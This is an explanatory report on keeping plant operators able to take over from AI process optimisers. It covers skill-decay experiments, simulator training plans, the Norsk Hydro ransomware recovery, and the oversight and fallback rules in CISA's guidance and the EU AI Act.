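| Workload | Fell by a factor of 1.75 | No clear effect |
| Fatigue | Fell by a factor of 1.40 | No clear effect |
| Trust | Rose by a factor of 1.36 | No clear effect |
| Engagement | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A student who normally caught 80% of the conflicts the automation missed would catch about 70% if their workload rose by one point. The table combines the two groups, but within the higher-automation group, students who were more engaged than the others did respond faster, by 3.4 seconds for each point of engagement.

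The result for trust seems odd, because people who trust software more might be expected to check it less. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen because people had a better sense of when the software would be right. But in the team's earlier experiment, with the same higher level of automation, rising trust slowed takeovers and workload had no effect. A plant would be unwise to use trust or workload ratings to decide who is fit to take over.

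Taking over could be harder in a plant than in this experiment, though a short delay may matter less, depending on the process. The experiment's software failed on one conflict in five, whereas the AI at Yokkaichi completed its whole trial without a manual takeover. Operators who have seen no failure for months may watch less closely than these students did, so their delay could be longer. A delay of 12 seconds hardly matters on a tank that takes nearly two hours to cool by ten degrees, but it could matter on a compressor. In the experiment, a single command resolved each conflict, while an operator who takes over a distillation column may have to keep adjusting it for hours.

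Giving operators a small share of the control might keep them more involved. In Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, people followed a moving target with a joystick while software corrected their errors. Their feeling of control began to decline only when the software did more than 90% of the correcting. Nobody had to take over from the software, so the experiment doesn't show whether feeling in control helps people do so.

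### Losing track of the plant and losing the skill

A poor takeover can result from not following the current situation or from having lost the skill, and these need different remedies:

| | Not following the situation | Lost skill |
|---|---|---|
| How soon it develops | Within minutes | Over weeks or years |
| Who is at risk | Even someone who ran the unit by hand yesterday | Even someone who has watched the screen all shift |
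| What it looks like on the tank | The operator doesn't know that the AI has been storing heat for two hours | The operator knows this but overcorrects with the steam valve |
| What helps | Recent trends, valve positions and a few minutes to read them | Practice |

A plant can use a simulator to test whether operators struggle after a takeover because they don't know the state of the process or because they lack manual skill. Some operators take over without warning, and others first get 15 minutes to study the process trends. If the extra time brings performance back to normal, the plant needs a better handover screen more than a course in manual control.

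The time an operator has to respond depends on the process. Bainbridge considers manual shutdown usable if the operator can take several minutes to work out what is happening. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic, however much the operator has practised.

### How quickly people forget a start-up

Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum has measured skill loss on a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. Trainees have three or four minutes to start up the plant by opening valves and switching on heaters in the right order and at the right moments. The more gas they produce, the better the start-up.

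In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students. The students trained for two hours in week 1 and started the plant again, without the manual, in week 3. In week 2, a quarter of them practised four start-ups with the manual. Another quarter did a single start-up as a test, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them. Others did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant, and the rest did nothing.

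The procedure had 13 steps. In the second experiment, it then branched according to a temperature, and in the third, students had to carry out another short sequence at the same time. The figures are average litres of gas:

| | Fixed sequence | Sequence with a branch | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1, group with no refresher | 337 | 396 | 490 |
| Week 3, no refresher | 83 | 19 | 44 |
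| Week 3, after computer exercises | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| Week 3, after one test start-up | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Week 3, after four practice start-ups | 207 | 106 | 294 |

Practice helped most when students had to divide their attention between two sequences. With the branching procedure, the refreshers taken together gave no statistically clear gain in output, and students who had only done the computer exercises produced almost nothing. Across all three experiments, refreshers reduced mistakes, and practice start-ups reduced them more than a test did.

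The fall from week 1 to week 3 overstates how much the students forgot, because the week 1 figure is each student's best of four attempts and the week 3 figure is the first attempt. The comparison between groups is fairer, but students who had a refresher had also used or thought about the procedure a week more recently than the others. Real operators would normally have the written procedure in front of them, which would help more with the order of the steps than with timing.

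A related experiment shows how quickly the skill comes back. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of 76 students on the fixed sequence after two weeks. On the first attempt, those who had practised in between produced about 257 to 276 litres, and those who had not produced 127 to 150. By the third attempt the groups no longer differed significantly. This fits a theory described by Frank and Kluge that people keep a skill in memory but lose quick access to it. Such a recovery would be of little help in a plant where the first attempt could spoil a day's product.

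Half the students in the later experiment first had to do a mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. Their stress hormone levels rose, but they started the plant just as well as the other students did. Their second task was to report a tank's level every 50 seconds, and they forgot this more often than the others. An operator under pressure might likewise operate the valves well but neglect the rest of the unit.

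Kluge and colleagues also gave a written test, and the refresher made no significant difference to the scores. Students who could no longer start the plant well could still answer questions about it, so a written test may not reveal that operators have lost the skill. This evidence is a little weak because the students took the test after five start-ups, which may have refreshed their knowledge.

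The two-week gap was short, and the participants were students with two hours' training. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 documents on complex tasks, including experiments with gaps that averaged 17 weeks and ran up to three years. It found that experience slows skill loss but does not prevent it, and that even a minor refresher helps.

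Their review also suggests that people forget fixed sequences with many timed steps fastest, and retain continuous tasks, in which they continually respond to the process, for longer. Holding a column's level by hand is closer to a continuous task, so operators at Yokkaichi may lose less skill than the start-up experiments imply. Bainbridge, however, expected fine control to suffer particularly. Both could be true if operators remember which way to move a valve but become worse at judging how far. Nobody seems to have tested this on operators who have supervised an AI for years.

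Kluge co-authored both start-up studies and the review, so they are not independent. There is also some evidence from working plants. Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge (2025), in *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!*, a report for Germany's vocational training institute, say that an earlier part of the project found automation-related loss of skill in chemical production. This happened mainly because staff had less direct experience of the equipment, which younger staff often had no chance to gain. Refresher training of the kind airlines require was rare.

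### What a simulator can teach

An operator training simulator models the plant with equations and shows the results on a copy of the control-room display. At each step, the software reads the valve positions the trainee has set and calculates how temperatures, levels and pressures change. An instructor can add faults, such as a frozen sensor or a pump that stops.

For the heated tank, one equation would do:

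change in temperature per hour = 0.1 × (20 − temperature) + heating

At 70 °C the cold inflow cools the tank by 5 °C an hour, so the steam has to add 5 °C an hour to hold that temperature. Suppose a trainee opens the valve until the steam adds 6 °C an hour. The tank will eventually settle at 80 °C, but after an hour it will have reached only about 71 °C. A trainee who expects a quicker response will open the valve further and overshoot. On a simulator that runs ten times faster than the real tank, a trainee can learn this in minutes without wasting steam.

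*ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators' performance in process industries* (Balaji, Shahab and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger example with a reactor, a distillation column and 11 process variables. When a variable leaves its range, an alarm beeps and the variable's label turns from black to red. The trainee opens a trend graph of the variable, decides which valve is responsible and moves a slider. If the variable is not back in range within two minutes, the simulated plant shuts down.

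A training simulator for an AI-controlled unit should model the equipment and run the plant's actual AI software, including its limits and its fallback, because an imitation might not make the same strange moves. *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs* (Kluge, Nazir and Manca, 2014) says that operators need to understand causes and effects well enough to simulate the plant mentally. This is harder when an optimiser changes several variables together. In a simulator, trainees can check their predictions by freezing the AI, moving one valve and seeing what else changes.

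Practice on Kluge's simulated plant clearly improved the students' later performance on it, but this does not show that they would have started a real plant better. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) came closer to working life by testing a virtual-reality refresher with 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. But this was a small group of trainees, and the emergencies were still simulated.

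A simulator's realism may matter less than whether the exercises are sensible. Klostermann and colleagues conclude that a simulator should reproduce how the task works more than how the equipment looks. In medicine, *Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation* (2025) reports a trial in which new anaesthesia residents learned to resuscitate newborns. A session at three months improved their skills at six months, whether that session used a realistic simulator or a computer screen. Fast, accurate reactions are an exception, according to Bainbridge, because people can learn them only on a realistic simulator.

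A simulator cannot include a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends teaching operators general strategies for working out unfamiliar problems. This advice seems especially relevant to AI, because engineers can list the ways a pump can fail more easily than the ways a learned model can go wrong.

### A training plan for one column

Suppose a column resembles the one at Yokkaichi, with an AI that moves two valves and no automatic fallback. Its operators need to practise four things. The exercises, pass marks and intervals here are suggestions:

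| Part | Exercise | Pass mark | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal supervision | Predict the AI's next move, then compare | Can state its aim, the nearest limit and both valve positions | Three times a shift |
| Recognising bad output | Judge ten simulated cases: four with a fault, six strange but correct | Catches all four faults and leaves the AI on in at least five of the others | Monthly |
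| Deactivation | Switch the AI off, confirm it from the controller, check the valves, tell the shift | Every step right on the first attempt, with a checklist | Monthly on the simulator, quarterly on the column |
| Manual running | Hold the level while the waste heat changes, then with a faulty sensor | Level within 5% of target, product within specification | Monthly on the simulator, quarterly on the column without the fault |

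Predicting the AI's moves gives operators a reason to look at the column, which filling in a log does not. It also lets them continue the comparison that operators at Yokkaichi could make during the advisory stage, so they already know the column's state if they have to take over.

Practice on bad output should also include correct moves that look wrong, such as BCOOLER's 47 °F setting. If every case contained a fault, operators would learn to switch the AI off each time. The faults could include a stuck level sensor, a wrong forecast of the waste heat and a model loaded with the wrong sensor scale. They should be staged on the simulator, because Bainbridge warns that deliberately making automation fail more often would destroy operators' trust in it.

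Deactivation is a short fixed sequence, the type of task people forget fastest, so it should have few steps and a checklist next to the switch. An instructor should score the first attempt, without a warm-up, because the skill loss that Kluge and colleagues found would no longer show by the third. At least some sessions should involve the whole crew, since teams can lose the habit of coordinating even when their members keep their individual skills, according to Klostermann and colleagues. They found no studies of refresher training for team coordination on complex tasks.

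New operators should practise the manual actions before they study how the parts of the system interact. Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, also recommends staged training for unusual control-room situations, followed by refreshers. Experienced operators can spend more time on diagnosis. Anyone returning from a long absence needs a full session before supervising alone. Sullivan, Elshenawy and colleagues (2019), in *Acquiring and Maintaining Technical Skills Using Simulation*, similarly match the frequency and intensity of medical training to how competent the person still is.

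No experiment shows that a month is the right interval between practice sessions for a column like this. The plant can start with monthly sessions and space them further apart if first-attempt scores stay high. If each session takes 90 minutes, monthly simulator practice takes 18 hours a year for each operator, not counting any further training the law requires.

### Manual practice on the real column

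Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or using simulators if that was impractical. Practice on the real column exposes operators to sticky valves and delays that a simulator may get wrong. It also shows that the switch works and that operators can control the column without the AI. But a plant will sensibly choose a calm day for live practice, and a real takeover may come during a disturbance, so operators still need simulator sessions to practise handling faults.

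One manual shift a month for each crew would use little extra steam, but it would give each operator less practice than it seems to. An eight-hour shift with an adjustment every 15 minutes has 32 adjustments, so four operators sharing them would each make eight a month. Shorter, more frequent sessions would spread the practice better and include more handovers, when operators have to deal with whatever the AI has just done.

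The larger cost may be the risk of spoiling product. Live practice pays for itself if

takeovers a year × reduction in the chance of a bad takeover × cost of a bad takeover > sessions a year × cost of a session

Suppose a manual session uses €300 of extra steam and has a 1% chance of spoiling €20,000 of product, for an average cost of €500. Four crews practising monthly would hold 48 sessions a year, at a cost of €24,000. If the AI fails twice a year and practice cuts the chance of a bad takeover from 30% to 10%, the sessions are worthwhile when a bad takeover costs more than €60,000. With quarterly sessions the threshold drops to €20,000, if they work as well as monthly ones.

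If the AI fails only once in ten years, the threshold for monthly sessions rises to €1.2 million. This complicates Bainbridge's conclusion about successful automation, because operators of a very reliable AI need more practice to stay ready, but each hour of it is less likely to prevent a loss. Such a plant should probably do most of its practice on a simulator, with a few live sessions to check that the simulator is still accurate. Preparing to run a whole site by hand, as the aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to after a cyberattack, would take more than sessions on one column.

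Some processes are too dangerous for live practice. If one wrong valve move could make a reactor overheat, the plant needs an automatic fallback or shutdown, and operators should practise on the simulator. Live practice on the column should start only when the process is steady and an experienced colleague is free to watch. The crew should agree beforehand on the level at which they will end the session, and alarms and safety cut-offs should stay on throughout. The AI can keep calculating in advisory mode, with its proposals hidden from the operator, so that the crew can later compare them with what the operator did.

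Operators may welcome practice at manual control. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

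## Norsk Hydro: running plants by hand after a cyberattack

In March 2019, criminals attacked the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro with ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attackers can demand money to unlock them. Many of Hydro's 35,000 employees, spread across 40 countries, had to work without their usual computers for weeks. The attack did not involve an AI controller, but it is one of the best-documented cases of a company running many plants by hand at once, because Hydro published regular updates on how much each business was producing.

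### What kept running and what stopped

The attackers got in through an infected email attachment in December 2018 and began encrypting computers around midnight on 19 March. They disabled about 500 servers and 2,700 PCs, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. Hydro itself shut down over 23,000 PCs and 3,000 servers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precusor Analysis Report* (2022). Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 22* explains that staff shut down many uninfected systems to contain the virus, and that the company had to clean the infected parts of the network before reopening the healthy ones.

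Accounts differ on who ordered the shutdown. BloombergQuint credits a worker at an operations centre in Hungary who followed a scripted procedure. *Understanding the Role of Leadership Competencies in Cyber Crisis Management* (Salviotti, Abbatemarco and colleagues) credits the head of infrastructure, who it says decided independently at about 3 a.m. In both accounts, the person who ordered it had the authority to disconnect the company without waiting for a meeting, whereas the operators at Yokkaichi phoned to ask if they could stop the AI.

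The effect on production varied widely across Hydro's businesses. On the first day, Hydro (2019) reported normal production in its energy business and in bauxite and alumina, the raw materials for aluminium. Its Norwegian smelters also kept running, with more manual work. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the manual work was partly a precaution to keep the smelters from being affected. Several plants in two other businesses, Rolled Products and Extruded Solutions, stopped temporarily because they could not connect to their production systems. Rolled Products was mostly back to normal within two days. Extruded Solutions, which presses aluminium through shaped dies to make parts such as window frames, took much longer to recover.

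On 21 March, Hydro was supplying some of its extrusion customers from stock. On 26 March, one extrusion unit, Building Systems, was still almost at a standstill. Hydro restarted it on 27 March at about 20% of capacity and had roughly doubled that by 28 March.

| Date in 2019 | Three main extrusion units | Building Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 21–22 March | About 50% (whole division) | Included in the 50% |
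| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost nothing |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% |
| 12 April | 85–90% by value (whole division) | Included in the 85–90% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of the lost production:

days of production lost = days elapsed × (1 − share of normal output)

The division lost 3.5 days of production during seven days at 50% output, another 0.5 during two days at 75%, and 2.4 during 16 days at about 85%. The total is 6.4 days, more than a third of it lost after most plants were running again. The estimate leaves out Building Systems' slower recovery but seems plausible. It implies a loss of about 18,500 tonnes by the end of March. Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) reports that the division's sales were 29,000 tonnes lower than a year earlier, and that the company had planned part of the fall before the attack.

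Hydro described operations as largely back to normal by the end of June. The IT department stayed in crisis mode until 19 July, according to Salviotti and colleagues, and Idaho National Laboratory says full recovery took more than a year.

Hydro's 2019 annual report estimated the attack's cost at NOK 650–750 million, as *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) notes. Hydro now gives a total of around NOK 800 million, or roughly $90 million at the time. Lost output doesn't fully explain these costs. In the second quarter, when most plants were producing near-normal amounts, the attack cost Hydro NOK 250–300 million. About NOK 100 million of this fell outside Extruded Solutions, although Hydro had reported normal production in all its other businesses from 22 March. Some of the money presumably paid for rebuilding computers, but a plant can also keep its output up by spending much more on labour.

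### Why some sites could work by hand

Two days into the crisis, Hydro's finance chief told BusinessLIVE (2019) that the critical issue was finding each customer's order and the recipe for making it. Hydro's largest aluminium plant, at Cressona in Pennsylvania, had its workers and machines, but without the order data its technicians didn't know what to make. Hydro has more than 50,000 dies, and workers normally rely on software to know which one to take off the shelf. Staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders by text or to personal email accounts. They printed the orders using old computers from a storeroom, and salespeople carried the sheets to the machines.

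A tube plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium had an easier time. A sales manager there happened to print the whole order book a few hours before anyone noticed the attack, and the site built a complete manual system around it, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. In Hamburg, staff had printed a list of 16,000 spare parts months earlier, and it became the most useful part of their emergency plan. A plant that relies on printouts has to decide how often to replace each one, because an order book is out of date within days, while a spare-parts list may still be useful after several months.

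Some machines could run without the usual computers. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) describes workers in Portland, Oregon, operating machines by hand to fill specific orders. But a plant at Magnor in Norway lost the program that ran its production line, and recovered only because a similar plant in Denmark had escaped the attack and could send a copy on a flash drive. The site electrician got the Danish-language program working. With an offline copy of its own, Magnor would not have had to rely on the Danish plant. A plant that expects to fall back on a conventional control program when it switches off an AI has the same reason to keep an offline copy of that program.

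Some plants used new computers instead of paper while they worked without the network. The IT team at Tønder in Denmark bought a server and 25 PCs, wrote a new shop-floor system, tested it and trained people to use it at four plants. A few clean computers that have never been on the company network may be a better fallback than paper for a plant with thousands of orders.

Retired employees came back to help, and the more detailed accounts suggest that they helped with paperwork rather than the machines. Briggs says they knew the old paper system, and BloombergQuint says those at Magnor helped to print and sort orders. BBC's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* gives a different impression when it says they helped colleagues run things "the old fashioned way". The case is better evidence that a plant can lose its knowledge of paperwork than that it can lose the manual skills that fade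 under automation. A plant can't count on retirees for either, because one that has used computers since it opened won't have any who remember another way of working.

The current workforce had limits too. Hydro's information security chief, whom Salviotti and colleagues quote, said that extra effort works for a week or two, and then "people start to collapse". Yet more than three weeks after the attack, Hydro reported in its *Update on cyber attack April 12* that near-normal production still required a lot of extra effort. The security chief wanted shift rosters, rest and meals planned in advance next time.

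### Losing the orders, the screens or the controllers

Hydro mainly lost business systems, which hold orders, recipes, stock records and invoices. Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues say in *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) that the ransomware did not directly affect control systems. But Idaho National Laboratory reports that the attackers encrypted operator screens, and it lists "loss of control" among the effects.

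Both accounts can be right, because operator screens often run on ordinary PCs and the controllers beneath them can keep working when those PCs fail. Idaho National Laboratory also uses "loss of control" broadly to include employees losing their workstations and servers. Its analysts worked from public reports, and their statement that all 35,000 employees worked manually for nearly a month seems inconsistent with Hydro's reports that some of its businesses were running normally.

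The heated tank shows why the distinction matters:

| What the plant loses | What happens at the tank | Suitable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| AI optimiser | The PID controller holds the fallback setpoint | Conventional control, with an operator checking the setpoint |
| Business systems | The PID controller holds 70 °C, but nobody knows what the next order needs | Printed orders and recipes, or separate computers |
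| Operator screens | The PID controller holds 70 °C, but the control room can't see or change it | A gauge and a local control panel, with someone at the tank |
| Process control | The steam valve stops responding to the temperature | A hand-operated valve and a thermometer, or a safe shutdown |

A plant needs separate fallbacks for losing its order records and losing control of its equipment, because a printed order book won't fix a stuck steam valve, and an operator who can work the valve by hand still needs to know what customers ordered. Operators also need to know when it is better to stop. Briggs quotes a Hydro manager who warned that heavy machinery can seriously injure people if it loses power in an uncontrolled way. Hydro reported no safety incidents from the attack.

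A cyberattack may disable more than the AI optimiser. Losing the optimiser alone is the mildest case in the table, provided that conventional control works. An optimiser in the cloud, like Google's, becomes unavailable as soon as the plant disconnects from the network. One inside the plant may keep running on the last steam price or production schedule it received. Its setpoints would then look normal but become steadily less suitable. A plant that isolates its network should switch such an optimiser off or check every input it uses.

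Losing business systems can also stop a process whose controls still work. Jeffries and colleagues cite Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company that shut down its whole pipeline in 2021 to limit an attack on its IT systems and took five days to restart it.

### What a test of fallback should measure

Hydro's experience suggests four measurements. The pass marks here are invented, for a single distillation column whose operators take over from an AI:

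| Measurement | What happened at Hydro | Possible pass mark for the column |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stable manual running | Building Systems was almost at a standstill after a week | Within limits after 60 minutes, and for the next four hours |
| Output that people can sustain | About half of normal in Extruded Solutions on days three and four | At least 70% of normal, all within specification |
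| People needed | Salespeople and retirees handled paper orders | No more than four a shift |
| How long they can continue | A week or two of extra effort | 72 hours in the test, and a workable roster for a month |

The first measurement needs a long period of stability, because the heated tank responds so slowly to a wrong valve position that an hour of steady readings would prove little. The second should count only product that the plant could sell, because a crew can easily maintain the flow by letting quality fall.

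The number of people on shift also determines how long a plant can continue. If shifts last eight hours, a week has 21 of them:

shifts each person works a week = people per shift × 21 ÷ qualified people

Suppose the column normally needs two people a shift, and 12 people are qualified to run it. Each works 3.5 shifts a week on the column and has time for other duties. If manual running takes four people a shift, each of the 12 has to work seven shifts a week, with no day off. They might manage that for a 72-hour test but be exhausted by the second week. To limit each person to five shifts a week, the plant would need 17 qualified people, so it would have to train five more or plan to shut the column down after a few days.

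The conditions of the test matter as much as the pass marks. An ordinary night crew should take the test without the engineers who designed the system or anyone brought in specially. They should not use anything an attack could remove, such as procedures or phone numbers stored on the company network. The crew can switch off the AI on the real column with the same precautions they take for manual practice, but blanking the operators' screens is safer on a simulator.

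### Proposals and drills

Jeffries and colleagues recommend that training include manual operation and simulated loss of control and loss of view (being unable to see what the process is doing). They also recommend planning for both partial and complete failure of IT equipment. Their advice is for industrial sites in general and includes no pass marks.

Chiu (2026), in *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, reviews research, official guidance and public incidents, and argues that a factory may have its servers back and still be unable to schedule work, check quality or ship anything. Chiu proposes that the factory first aim for the smallest level of production that is safe, trustworthy and useful. This would help in choosing the output a plant must reach in a test, because managers would have to decide in advance which products to make by hand and which to drop. Chiu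 adds that manual running needs explicit limits, safety checks and criteria for ending it. Chiu suggests directions for future benchmarks but does not provide a working test.

Chiu also warns against assuming that the newest backup is clean. This complicates rollback after an attack on an AI-controlled plant, because an earlier model may have been on the same network as the intruders for months. The intruders at Hydro had access for more than three months. The plant would need an offline copy of the model and its settings, and a way to check that nobody had altered them.

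Proposals specifically for AI-controlled plants are at an early stage. One for petrochemical plants would require proof that a unit can run for 72 hours without AI, and would set a target, such as 30 minutes, for reaching stable manual control. So far its worked example is a fictional tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a failure without touching the plant. Published results from a real drill are hard to find. The Trane trials came closest, because conventional rules took over from the AI every other day, but that tested a handover to other software. At Yokkaichi, where people would have to take over, published accounts describe four years of successful AI control but no test of how long the operators could now manage without it.

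## What official guidance and law require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the joint guidance that nine government agencies issued in December 2025 requires a plant to test how long its operators could manage without an AI optimiser. The voluntary guidance covers training, control over AI features and the return to conventional control. The Act is binding, but its rules on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and probably won't cover an optimiser that only saves energy.

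### The joint principles of December 2025

CISA and its eight partner agencies published their principles on 3 December 2025. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The principles are mainly for companies that want to use machine learning, large language models or AI agents in the critical infrastructure they run.

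In their advice on training, the agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may misinterpret its outputs. They therefore want operators to learn the basics of AI, to check its outputs against other evidence, and to know what to do when an output is invalid. The other evidence can be a temperature or vibration sensor, a voltage reading or the operator's own senses. In the case of BCOOLER's 47 °F setting, a third thermometer would have helped show which of the two sensors was wrong. The agencies also want operators to keep up their skills, but they don't say that anyone should regularly run the plant by hand.

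The agencies advise companies to specify in their contracts with suppliers when certain AI features can be switched on or off, "with control given to the operator". Here "operator" seems to mean the company that runs the plant, not the person in the control room. A company could follow this advice and still have its shift crew phone a manager for permission to stop the AI, as happened at Yokkaichi. The agencies also suggest asking whether a product can work without constant access to the supplier's cloud, which would matter if a plant had to disconnect its network, as Hydro did.

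The agencies advise companies to set thresholds for switching to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below a required level of performance or safety. They suggest no values for these thresholds. They also say every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control, as BCOOLER's automatic exits did. The agencies list these two fallbacks side by side, although operators who have not run a column by hand for four years may be a much weaker fallback than a PID controller.

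The agencies want companies to log the AI's decisions, with their times, inputs and outputs, under an identity separate from that of any person or ordinary machine. An operator coming on shift could then find out that the AI, not a colleague, had raised a setpoint at 2 a.m.

The most restrictive advice is to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. If this means that a person must approve every action, the closed-loop systems at Google and Yokkaichi conflict with it. But the agencies also describe intervention points, where a person steps in because of a safety threshold, another sensor or a change of state. When the NSA, one of the nine agencies, announced the principles, it recommended a human in the loop for "critical decisions" (NSA, 2025). Involving a person only in such cases seems more workable, since Google's operators found it too much work to handle every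 recommendation themselves.

The agencies also prefer designs that send data out of the plant's control network without giving outside systems a permanent way in. An advisory system can work like this, because a person enters the recommended setpoint. Closed-loop control from the cloud is harder to reconcile with this advice because the optimiser needs a route back into the plant. A company following the advice would probably run its optimiser on site.

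The agencies encourage operators to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its outputs. But they call it "an open question" whether explainable AI is adequate for plants, because its tools are designed to help AI developers. Methods exist for explaining predictive controllers, but the question remains open because tests with real plant operators are hard to find. The agencies also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

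### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops and supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. A company that builds an optimiser for its own plant is both. Articles 13, 14 and 26 contain the main rules on information, oversight and training, and apply only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply clear instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could create risks, the data it needs and the ways people can oversee it. They must also describe any changes to the system that the provider has planned, which for an optimiser like BCOOLER should include daily retraining. The Act doesn't mention forecast periods or exploration, so operators might not learn about them unless the provider recognises that they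 affect how people interpret the system's actions. The provider also gives the instructions to the company, which still has to adapt them for operators on the night shift.

Article 14 concerns the design of the system. The people overseeing it must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
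- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 thus covers the power to intervene and also the understanding that the operators at Three Mile Island lacked.

The stop button suits a single machine better than a plant optimiser. If an optimiser moves a valve directly, stopping it may leave the software in a safe state but the valve with no controller. Article 14 does not specify what should control the process after the stop. Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, mentions backup or fail-safe plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

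Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The authority requirement would be relevant to the phone calls at Yokkaichi, because operators who have to ask before stopping the AI arguably lack that authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before using it at the workplace. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed could endanger people, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

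### Whether a plant optimiser is high-risk

A system can become high-risk through the product it belongs to or through its use in critical infrastructure. The product route covers AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, if the product needs an independent assessment. The infrastructure route matters more for most plant optimisers, and it has three conditions. The AI must be a safety component. It must help run road traffic, essential digital infrastructure such as data centres, or a water, gas, heating or electricity supply. And according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the company using it must be designated by its government as a critical entity under a separate directive.

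The list of sectors alone excludes many plants. It includes data centres, district heating, district cooling and natural gas treatment, so a gas plant like Aramco's at Fadhili could qualify if it were in the EU. It does not cover oil refining or a butadiene column like the one at Yokkaichi. The draft guidelines also exclude safety components in nuclear energy production, which other laws govern.

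*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation does not count unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

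Consider a water company that is a designated critical entity. It buys an optimiser that runs its pumps when electricity is cheap, and it has separate equipment that stops the pumps if the pressure in the pipes gets too high or too low. These are invented cases, and the last column is a reading of the amended law and the draft guidelines:

| AI system | Purpose | If it fails | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
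| Pump optimiser with separate pressure protection | Save energy | The company pays more for electricity | Probably not |
| The same optimiser without separate protection | Save energy | A main could burst, or dirty water could enter the pipes | Probably yes |
| AI that monitors pressure and stops the pumps | Prevent damage | A main could burst | Yes |

The first two rows describe identical software with different equipment around it. The equipment matters because the European Commission wants assessors to consider whether a backup system that directly protects the infrastructure could prevent the harm. A safety instrumented system therefore affects the optimiser's legal status as well as the plant's safety, so a company should not quietly remove the separate protection once the optimiser has proved reliable. If removing it changes the optimiser's intended purpose and makes it high-risk,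 the company may take on the provider's duties.

Under the draft guidelines, switching a system from closed-loop to advisory mode does not in itself take it out of the high-risk class. The class depends on the system's intended purpose, and a provider can't avoid the rules simply by adding a person who approves the output. Even so, people's role seems to affect how examples are classified. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page of cases, counts AI that detects anomalies in power-grid data as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability. The same page says that such AI is not high-risk when it detects anomalies for a human operator to check, because it only adds to the operator's information. A grid company could easily describe the same product either way.

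It is also unclear how the law treats a risk to property alone. The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but the exception for optimisers mentions only "health and safety". If a cooling optimiser's failure could ruin a hall of servers without hurting anyone, a company might dispute which wording applies. A fallback to full cooling, like Vigilent's, would make the dispute less important.

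On this reading, the rules for high-risk systems would probably not apply to Google's cooling system, BCOOLER or the Yokkaichi AI. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, because an energy-saving optimiser that fails behind a working safety system mostly wastes energy, and the rules would add cost to something that reduces emissions. But the test covers only what happens when the AI fails. Another of the main dangers is that operators can lose the skill to run a unit over years of faultless AI control, and the Act would not require their employer to do anything specific about it.

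### What applies in December 2026

The amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged but delayed the rules for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months:

| Rules | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Article 4, on AI literacy, for all AI systems | Already, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
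| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent safety requirements for AI in machinery, under the machinery rules | By 2 August 2028 |

Article 4 is therefore the only one of the four articles now in force, and the only one that will ever apply to an optimiser that isn't high-risk. It used to require companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July they have instead had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account people's experience and the context in which they use the system. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union says it changed the rule because of the burden on smaller companies and because strict obligations would not suit everyone.

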